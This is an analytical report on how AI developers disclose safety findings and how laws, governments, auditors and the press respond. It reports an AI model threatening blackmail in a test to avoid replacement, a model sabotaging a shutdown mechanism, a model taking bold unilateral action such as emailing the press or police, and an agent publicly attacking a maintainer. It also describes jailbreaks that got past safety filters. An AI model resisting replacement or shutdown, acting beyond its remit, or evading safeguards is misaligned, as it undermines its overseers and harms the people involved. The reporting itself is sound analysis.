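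To prevent box-ticking, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and look for unexpected failures, like the security specialists companies hire to break into their computer systems. They also want every audit report to state its assurance level, so that readers don't confuse an audit based on three weeks of queries with one based on three years of access. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company, require other team members to disclose theirs, and impose a waiting period on people who move between developers and auditors. These rules could be hard to follow in a field with so few experts, many of whom hold shares in AI companies. One compromise would let recent employees of a developer do specific technical tasks but not lead the audit.

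Brundage and colleagues think an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. This would discourage the company from hiding evidence, but only if the auditor is free to offend it. They therefore want research into ways to fund auditors without relying on the companies being audited. They also want policymakers to set up a body to inspect auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. A similar board has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere.

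## How governments and regulators act on what developers publish

Governments can do more with a safety report than auditors can. Officials can learn about a danger early, penalise the company if the report is false, or restrict the model because of the report's warnings. A company has less reason to be frank if it thinks its warnings could get a model taken off the market than if it expects officials only to note them.

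### Reports as information

Developers usually learn about a new danger before anyone else. They are more likely to report it to officials who want to prepare for it than to officials who want someone to blame, which is a good reason for governments to treat reports simply as information.

The need is greatest for models that developers use inside the company, because the public may not know these exist. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) want companies to disclose how long such models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. If that share fell from 90% to 20% in a year, officials would know that a flawed model had far more chances to damage its successor, whatever its test scores. Charnock and colleagues would have companies publish summaries and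 send the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties.

California already receives some of this information under SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The definition of catastrophic risk covers foreseeable contributions to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

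Developers must also tell the same office about critical safety incidents. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a notification contains the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Qualifying incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. System cards report many cases of misbehaviour provoked in tests, so officials could learn from these notifications about the cases that readers of the cards are least likely to see.

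Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a developer's report to regulators must also describe how the company itself has used the model and expects to use it, including to build and oversee other models.

Officials learn still more by testing models themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters. According to Charnock and colleagues, the testers found several ways past them, including *universal jailbreaks*, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for this kind of access, under which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release.

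### Reports as statements a company must stand behind

Readers can put more trust in a report if the company would be penalized for lying. In the earlier example, a reassuring report from a company that hid half its failures left a reader only 64% confident that the model was safe. If the threat of a penalty led the company to hide only a fifth of its failures, the same report would leave that reader 77% confident. A law that imposed such a penalty would make every honest report more useful, including those from companies that never intended to lie.

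SB 53, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far third parties were involved, and what else it did to follow the framework. It can meet this second requirement by including the summaries in a system card.

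The law bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts a statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere company can still break the law if it had no reasonable basis for the statement.

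Proving a violation could be hard. For example, Anthropic's summary of its February staff survey claimed more than the answers supported. But METR agreed that the risk was very low, so the state would struggle to show that the error was material. Anthropic could also argue that it had drawn a reasonable conclusion from talking to its staff.

The penalty is also small for a company of Anthropic's size. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, and Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes at the revenue rate Kahn reported for August 2026. A public finding that a company had lied about catastrophic risk would probably cost it far more than the fine.

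Anyone can compare a company's framework with its system card, but comparing either with the company's test logs usually requires legal powers or the company's permission. SB 53 helps by regulating redactions. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Investigators who later suspected that a company had removed an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret could ask for that version.

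California's law is weaker on what developers must test, because they define their own thresholds. If a company weakens its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Critics can then read the changes, but the law doesn't let officials reject them. California also doesn't require outside audits. An earlier draft would have required them from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties and how far those parties took part. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which should give its officials an outsider's account of whether a company's records support its claims.

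The EU has stronger tools. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Among other grounds, it can fine a developer for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it has since made its first binding requests for information. It can therefore demand the results of a failed test that a company left out of its system card, whereas the company could refuse the same request from a journalist.

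The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it does not give American officials comparable powers over the companies that signed it.

### Reports as admissions of danger

Some officials may want to restrict a model because its developer has said it is dangerous. The best argument for this is that better evidence may not exist until the harm has happened, since the developer has usually tested the model more than anyone else. Officials who ignored such a warning would find it hard to defend their decision after an attack.

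Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

However, when developers admit a danger, they usually also give a reassuring account of the protections against it, as Anthropic did in its card for Mythos 5.1. An official who quotes the admission to justify a ban needs a reason to disbelieve the reassurance. One possible reason is that the admission goes against Anthropic's interests and the reassurance does not. Tests showing that the filters fail would be a much better reason.

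### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic warned about its models more prominently than most developers, and in 2026 the US government took severe action against it twice. The documents point mainly to causes other than those warnings, although the actions look like punishment for candour.

The first dispute was over a contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic in a decision posted in full as *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. According to the ruling, the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed with two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, because its training and testing had led it to believe that Claude was not yet safe for either.

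The Pentagon had not previously treated Anthropic as a risk. It had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and had worked under similar limits since March 2025. When Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Anthropic's executives on 24 February, he praised Claude's capabilities and raised no concern about its security. He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop the exceptions, and they refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for foreign spies, terrorists and other hostile actors.

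Lin found that the evidence supported an inference that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. In its records, the Pentagon cited the company's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. Duffy notes in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that a senior defence official said more than a week before the deadline that the department would make Anthropic "pay a price".

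The courts have since divided, partly because Hegseth used two laws. In August, Lin set aside the designation under the first, which applies to sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The second covers "any person" who may manipulate a product, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority found Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the law did not require bad intentions. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. The dissenting judge thought Congress had been worried about foreign saboteurs, not an American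 company that openly builds restrictions into its products. In November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported that Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, also objected to the limits on use. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) summarises the institute's argument that private companies should not "dictate the terms of war" and that the government may treat a supplier's claim to a veto as a supply-chain concern. Her summary does not use Anthropic's system cards or risk reports against the company.

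The recorded grounds for the designation were therefore Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, restrictions trained into Claude and, on Lin's reading, criticism in the press. They did not include published safety tests. Anthropic's safety concerns still mattered, because they explain why it refused the term and what it said in public. The appeals court's reasoning could also make developers less willing to disclose their safeguards, since a system card that describes a trained restriction is evidence that the restriction exists.

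### The June restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second dispute was more closely related to safety reports. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

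Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), notes that he gave no basis for the restrictions. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, adds that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible.

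The immediate cause was a finding by another company. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and contacted Anthropic. From here the accounts differ:

- An official told Axios, for *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the government sent the letter after failing to get Anthropic to pause the release.
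- Another official, in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the way the company had responded to the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that it had never refused to fix a problem.
- Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports.

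None of these explanations cites Anthropic's own safety reports as grounds for the order, but the company's warnings may have made the order easier to defend. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) argues that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government's finding of a military-intelligence risk a factual basis in the public record. Anthropic had contributed to that record by warning about Mythos's hacking abilities and keeping the model from wide release. The same lawyers thought that a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds was unprecedented, and that Commerce had previously treated remote access to software as outside export controls.

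In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* of 18 June 2026, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, requested the missing technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other public models had the same capability. Anthropic answered the second question in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reporting that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Fox Business contradicted this account, reporting that the workaround had opened up the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. According to Anthropic, the government's testers at CAISI agreed that Fable 5's safeguards had been "extraordinarily strong" even before the company improved them. If CAISI published its evaluation, outsiders could see whether it supported the order.

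The earlier feud may also have played a part. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the order "smacks of an ongoing vendetta" even if the security concern was real. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why Commerce had singled Anthropic out. Officials also seem to have been worried about capabilities in general, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, on 26 June, at the government's request. But Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request, and the feud might explain some of that difference.

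The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised officials earlier access to new models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and an advance look at its reports on misuse. The dispute therefore left the government better informed, though most of what Anthropic promised would go to officials and not to the public.

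Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. With a shared scale, the two sides would have known which facts they were arguing about in June, though it would not have settled who was right.

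### Whether companies will say less

Neither action was based on a published safety report, but companies may still conclude that it is safer to say less. Groups that filed briefs in Lin's court warned that the measures against Anthropic would discourage open discussion of AI safety. A policy expert told Fox Business that the administration takes a tough stance when a company leads the conversation on safety and then seems reluctant to deal with a problem. On that view, officials hold a company to a higher standard if it is known for candour.

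Laws against false statements could also discourage developers from discussing risks. A comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the law's ban on false statements gives companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts, since a company that says nothing can't make a false statement. The good-faith exception should protect most honest remarks, but a cautious lawyer may prefer not to rely on it. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to disclose more than the minimum, so a nervous company could publish only the required summaries.

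In the earlier model of publication, even a small threat of government restriction might be enough to stop a careful developer from publishing. The developer's net gain from publishing was 6. Suppose an alarming report also brings some chance of a restriction that would reduce its payoff by 80. If the developer believes that chance is above 7.5%, it expects to lose more than 6 and stops publishing, whatever the true chance is. When a government acts by private letter and doesn't publish its reasons, companies have little to base a better estimate on.

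Mandatory publication is meant to take the decision about whether to publish away from the company. If the chance of a restriction is 10%, publishing leaves the careful developer 2 units worse off than staying silent, so any penalty for silence above 2 would make it publish again. A much larger penalty would make careless developers publish too. Readers would then have more reports but would have to judge companies by what the reports contained.

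A law can more easily make a company publish its results than make it look for bad ones. A developer that fears the consequences of a failed test can run fewer tests, put less effort into them, or set its thresholds higher. SB 53 leaves most of these choices to the developer. The Commission's power to run its own evaluations addresses this problem better, since a company gains little by avoiding a test that officials can run themselves.

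Confidential reporting would ease some of the worry. Charnock and colleagues recommend it for details that could embarrass a company or help its rivals, but they concede that regulators may still dislike what they read. A company in Anthropic's position may fear the government more than any other reader. It might be more candid with an office that cannot restrict its models, such as California's Office of Emergency Services, than with the Commerce Department.

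General rules would also make candour less risky than one-off orders do. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, calls on Congress to replace "haphazard lurches" with a law that includes basic transparency requirements. If the same published threshold applied to every developer, a company could predict the consequences of an admission, and a rival with an equally dangerous model would gain less by keeping quiet. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the voluntary scheme. That threat may well persuade companies to show officials their models before release, but it gives them no reason to publish more.

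Anthropic has the most reason of any company to disclose less, but so far it has not obviously done so. In its August risk report, less than three months after the June order, it disclosed Model 2 and the gap in its filters. Outsiders cannot see what the report might have included without the order.

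## What press coverage keeps and loses from a safety report

Most people who hear about a system card hear about it from a news story, and a reporter with a few hundred words has to leave out nearly everything. In May 2025, many outlets covered the same test from the 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4, so readers can compare their stories with the original.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. Some implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and others implied that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also used the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, to tell the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

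Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the engineer's affair if the replacement went ahead. It did this in 84% of runs when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared Opus 4's values. It did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but Anthropic gave no figure for that version. The widely reported 84% is therefore the lower of the two rates, and the system card's account of the test doesn't include the number of runs.

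Anthropic added several caveats. Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the testers designed the scenario to leave it only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Anthropic found that such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. The model nearly always described its actions openly, and it did not seem to have the same tendency in ordinary contexts. Anthropic concluded that its concerns about the model did not amount to "a major new risk", but it acknowledged that a more capable model with more powerful tools might carry somewhat more risk.

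"84%" and "rare" are compatible. The 84% is how often the model resorted to blackmail once the testers had built the whole situation, while "rare" describes how hard it was to get extreme behaviour at all. If one conversation in ten million put the model in an equivalent position, an 84% rate would mean about eight cases of blackmail in every 100 million conversations. The test did not estimate how often such a situation arises, which readers would need to know to judge how worried to be.

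### How four outlets reported it

Four of the early reports were the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail*, Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* and, in Fortune, *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025). All four told readers that the company or its emails were fictional. They differed on most of the other details:

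| Report | Mentions the instruction about goals | Mentions that the model had only two options | How often it blackmailed | Quotes "rare and difficult to elicit" about blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Yes | Yes | "Often" | Yes |
| Axios | No | No | "On multiple occasions" | No |
| Fox Business | Yes | Yes | 84% | No |
| Nolan | Yes | Yes | "Most" scenarios | No |

No report gave both the 84% and the word "rare". Someone who read only the BBC could reasonably think blackmail was unusual for this model, and someone who read only Fox Business could think it was normal, though neither outlet misquoted Anthropic. Axios left out the instruction and the two options, so its readers could easily assume the model had chosen blackmail from a wide range of possibilities. It did mention that the model had tried less drastic steps first. In Fortune, Nolan added her own judgement, calling the test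 "fictional and highly contrived".

Fox Business kept the most detail about the test but made the most consequential mistake. Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which required stricter safeguards than it had used before, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Axios explained that the rating was largely about weapons, but Fox Business wrote that the model's "concerning behavior" had led to it. A reader would conclude that Anthropic had tightened its security because of the blackmail, when the company had judged that such behaviour posed no major new risk.

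The headlines kept less of the safety report than the articles did. Shibu (2025) gave the 84% blackmail rate just below the headline of an Entrepreneur article, *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*, and explained that the model had been choosing between blackmail and deactivation. But the headline itself turned a rate from a staged test into a prediction about the reader. IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* opened by reporting that the model had threatened "engineers who tried to deactivate it", as though the engineers and their secrets were real.

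### The story a year later

In June 2025, Anthropic published a larger study of the same behaviour. The programmer and blogger Willison noted in *Agentic Misalignment* that the study covered 16 models and emphasised that the problem was not unique to Anthropic's own. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had got a perfect score on this newer test, in which Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

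Some outlets later retold the story less accurately than the first reports had. Fortune (2026) wrote that "across 16 models, Claude threatened blackmail", which attributed its competitors' results to Claude along with its own. Futurism's *Blame Game* said the model had blackmailed "a human user", although the victim was a character in some emails. The 96% figure comes from a different test than the 84%, so readers who remembered the 84% could wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

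The perfect scores are encouraging, but the test was famous by then, and later models may have recognised it from their training data.

### What readers concluded

The evidence about readers' reactions is anecdotal. Goldman (2025) wrote in the Fortune article *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that people she knew had called the results "scary" and "crazy", but that she preferred "transparent". These reactions are compatible because her acquaintances were describing the model, while she was describing the company.

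Most of the anger Goldman reports was about another finding in the same card, a behavior people called "ratting". If Opus 4 could use a command line, was told to take initiative and saw evidence of serious wrongdoing by its user, it would frequently take bold action, which could include emailing the press or the police. This is arguably more worrying for customers than the blackmail, because it could happen to a business whose files merely looked incriminating. Some critics said the results would make people distrust Anthropic as well as its model.

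That second conclusion is hard to justify from the card alone. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed live during training. Anthropic therefore found these problems in the first models it had examined this closely, and a developer that had never looked would have had nothing to report. A reader who thinks less of Anthropic because of the finding needs some reason to think that its competitors' models would have done better. The 16-model study later gave readers reason to think that they would not have.

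Sacks drew a different conclusion. On Fox Business in April 2026, he called the research "irresponsible" and said its creators had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get the result they wanted, according to JBizNews' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He argued that the model was following instructions and that blackmail was its only logical choice. But the instruction described in the card was to think about long-term goals, not to blackmail anyone, and the model did not resort to blackmail in 16% of the runs behind the well-known figure.

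*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends tests that take hundreds of attempts to produce a result, because they can reveal what triggers a behaviour. The post also suggests timing how long people need to get a model to misbehave, to learn more about how likely the behaviour is. If reporters had been able to write that a skilled tester needed three weeks to produce the behaviour, readers might have understood the risk better than they could from "84%" or "rare".

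Sacks also said that nobody had seen similar behaviour outside such tests. Anthropic (2026) has since pointed to a case that comes close. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

### Whether coverage teaches developers to say less

Goldman worried that other companies would see the backlash and become "less forthcoming" about their own models. Anthropic hoped for the opposite, and Michael Gerstenhaber, who led its AI platform, had told her before the launch that openness would pressure every developer to become safer.

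Her examples could not settle the matter. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, and Google had published a thin model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. Both happened before the blackmail stories appeared, so the companies had other reasons for saying little. OpenAI had also just opened a public website with its safety test results.

The backlash has not obviously silenced Anthropic. A year later, it was running new simulations of the same kind on models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese firm DeepSeek. But Goldman's prediction was about Anthropic's competitors, who saw the backlash and could choose to avoid one themselves.

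Those competitors have not obviously retreated. OpenAI's 2026 system cards discuss how its models deceive users, and Google's safety reports have become very long. But Goldman's prediction is hard to test, because California's SB 53 and the EU's rules came into effect in the meantime, and the companies might have written less without them. The companies could also have avoided the kind of test that leads to headlines about blackmail, and outsiders would have no way to know.

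Competitors have less to gain from silence than Goldman's argument assumes, because other people can test their models. Anthropic published results for its rivals' models as well as its own. Within days of the Opus 4 launch, Palisade Research, an outside firm, reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down. A developer that expects outsiders to find a problem anyway may prefer to describe it first, in its own words. This reasoning doesn't apply to models that a company uses only internally, because outsiders can't test them.

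### Credulous and negative at once

Critics of AI journalism often complain that reporters repeat whatever the companies tell them, while people in the industry find coverage relentlessly gloomy, and some research supports each view.

In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, said that journalists tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. This was his impression, given in an interview and not based on a sample. In the same article, Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, blamed the speed of the news, saying that reporters move on to the next release before anyone knows whether the last product worked.

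Firmer evidence comes from *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a 2024 research review by Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. In a 2018 study of British news, nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found very few critical voices, and a review of 30 published studies found that most reported largely positive coverage. Much of this work predates the boom in generative AI, so it is weak evidence about the tone of coverage now.

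More recent research describes a more cautious press. *Less hype, more drama* examined coverage in leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's account of the study, the coverage was more critical than people had assumed, though it often treated the advance of AI as inevitable.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, October 2026) made a much larger comparison, using 12,924 English-language articles from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The articles date from January 2022 to September 2024. About 8,900 were mainly about AI, and the rest were included for comparison. Two language models read each article and summarised its moral in a sentence and a few keywords, such as "risk" or "progress". People checked the keywords for 100 articles and found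 most of them relevant.

North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral. Piper and Pearman think this mostly reflects the generally negative tone of North American news. They estimated that 33.1% of the region's AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8% of its other articles, and the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5.0 points once they accounted for sentiment.

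In the instructions that Piper and Pearman reproduce, the language models had to judge whether the article presented *AI* positively or negatively. An article that warns about AI will usually present it negatively, so adjusting for sentiment removes some of the caution that Piper and Pearman were trying to explain. That judgment is also an odd one to ask for when an article is mainly about something else. The 15.1-point difference is more reliable than the explanation for it.

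The two complaints are compatible because a story's tone is separate from how carefully the reporter checked its claims. A reporter who repeats a company's claim without checking it writes a credulous story, which will be positive if the claim is a boast and negative if it is a warning, whether about blackmail or about Claude Mythos Preview. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three American dailies, found that coverage was generally cautious but became more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. When a developer's message is alarming, relying on the developer should make coverage more negative.

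None of the four early reports on the blackmail test quoted an independent researcher on whether it was well designed. Axios interviewed two Anthropic executives, and the BBC quoted a post by an Anthropic researcher. Three of the four cited Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model, but its remarks came from Anthropic's system card and concerned other tests. A reader of all four might have thought that four outlets had confirmed the result, when they had all reported one company's account of its own experiment. Scepticism about the method appeared later, presumably after most readers had stopped following the story.

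### When reporting makes safety pay

News coverage could make AI safer if it drove customers away from careless companies. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) examines this possibility with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people copy whoever is doing better.

In each round of the model, one user meets one developer. The developer makes either a safe product, at an extra cost, or an unsafe one. The user then adopts or refuses it. Adoption benefits the developer either way, but the user gains from a safe product and loses more from an unsafe one. Users can adopt everything, refuse everything, or follow one of two kinds of news outlet. A careful outlet investigates developers and is usually right about them, but following it costs the user something. A careless outlet is free and recommends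 at random.

Only the followers of careful outlets treat safe and unsafe developers differently, so only they can make safety profitable. From the payoffs in the model, safe development earns more than unsafe development when

share of users following careful outlets × (2 × accuracy − 1) × value of adoption > cost of safety

If adoption is worth 0.4 to a developer, the outlets are right 90% of the time and safety costs 0.1, at least 31% of users have to follow them. The required share rises quickly if reporting is less accurate or safety is more expensive:

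| Accuracy of careful outlets | Share needed if safety costs 0.1 | Share needed if safety costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31% | 63% |
| 80% | 42% | 83% |
| 70% | 63% | Impossible |
| 60% | Impossible | Impossible |

Users also need a reason to follow good reporting. Suppose a user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, and gives up 0.05 to follow a careful outlet. If the outlet is 90% accurate, following it is better than refusing every product only if more than about 30% of developers are safe, and better than trusting every developer only if fewer than about 88% are. The model therefore tends to cycle. Good reporting leads developers to make safe products, users stop following it because nearly every product is safe, and unsafe developers return to exploit them until the reporting is worth following again.

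The outcome also depends on the starting point. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million combinations of strategies, and 38.6% of them ended with every developer making unsafe products and every user refusing them. In smaller simulated populations, where individuals occasionally tried something new, users and developers could escape this state.

The model makes strong assumptions. Each user follows at most one outlet, outlets make random mistakes but have no bias for or against AI, and there is no government. Unsafe products harm only the people who choose to use them, so the model covers a chatbot that gives bad medical advice but not one that helps a stranger build a weapon. Users have much less reason to switch away from the second chatbot, since most of the victims would be other people.

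The assumption about random mistakes matters most for safety reports. In the real cases Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention, the companies had not volunteered the bad news. For example, the Guardian revealed that Apple's contractors were listening to private Siri recordings, and Vox uncovered contracts that stopped former OpenAI employees from criticising the company. A system card, by contrast, gives reporters bad news about the company that wrote it, but no information about a competitor that wrote less.

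Suppose alarming stories lead careful readers to adopt a safe and open developer's product only 40% of the time, and an unsafe and silent developer's 60% of the time. If half of all users follow such coverage, and adoption is again worth 0.4, the safe developer earns 0.08 from them and the unsafe one earns 0.12, even before subtracting the safe developer's spending on safety. Such coverage would penalise the behaviour it was supposed to encourage, as Goldman fears. Reporters could reduce that penalty by asking the silent developer for its own test results and writing a story if it refused.

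## What missing reports and changed commitments tell observers

Economists have a well-known argument that observers can infer a great deal from a developer's refusal to publish its test results. The argument is stronger for a developer that publishes no system card at all than for one that leaves a single bad result out of a long card.

### Why silence can be evidence

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who knows several facts about his product. He can report or conceal each fact but cannot lie, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume the hidden facts are very bad. The salesman then does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year.

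Suppose five developers have models of quality 1 to 5, where 5 is the safest. Each can prove its quality at no cost and wants readers to think as well of its model as possible. Readers know that there is one developer of each quality, but not which is which. At first they value a silent developer at 3, the average of all five. The two best developers can do better than that by publishing, so they publish, and the average of the silent falls:

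| Developers still silent | What a silent developer is worth on average | Who now gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Economists call this process *unravelling*. A reader who understands it can skip to the last row and treat any silent developer as the worst of the five.

If AI developers met Milgrom's conditions, governments would not need to require system cards. But while outsiders can easily see that a model has no system card, they can rarely tell when a 200-page card omits a test, because they have no list of the tests the company ran. Unravelling therefore gives readers a reason to be suspicious when a card is missing, but it helps them much less with selective disclosure inside a published one.

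Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, explains that publishing may require a company to pay to produce or verify the information, or may help its competitors. If publishing has drawbacks equal to 1.2 points of quality for each of the five developers, the process stops early. The developers of quality 4 and 5 publish, the other three stay silent, and readers value each silent developer at 2, the average of their qualities. The developer of quality 3 stays silent even though it is average among the five, because publishing would leave it with only 1.8.

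Readers should be less suspicious of missing information when that information would help a rival. A company has an obvious commercial reason to withhold its methods for speeding up AI research, but it is much harder to find one for hiding whether it tested a model before releasing it.

### Developers with nothing to show

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without helping a competitor. According to Smith, Dye's explanation is that some managers have no information and cannot prove it. Managers with bad news can then keep quiet and be mistaken for managers with no information.

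Suppose five of ten developers have test results, and their models have qualities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The other five have no results, and their models average 3. If the developers with the models rated 1 and 2 stay silent, readers see seven silent developers whose models average about 2.6. The developer with the model rated 3 does better by publishing, but the two with lower results would look worse if they published, so they stay silent and unravelling stops.

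The result depends on how many developers could plausibly have nothing to show:

| Share of developers with no results | Who hides | Value of silence | Chance that a silent developer is hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Quality 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 10% | Quality 1 | 1.7 | 64% |
| 20% | Qualities 1 and 2 | 2.1 | 62% |
| 50% | Qualities 1 and 2 | 2.6 | 29% |
| 80% | Qualities 1 and 2 | 2.9 | 9% |

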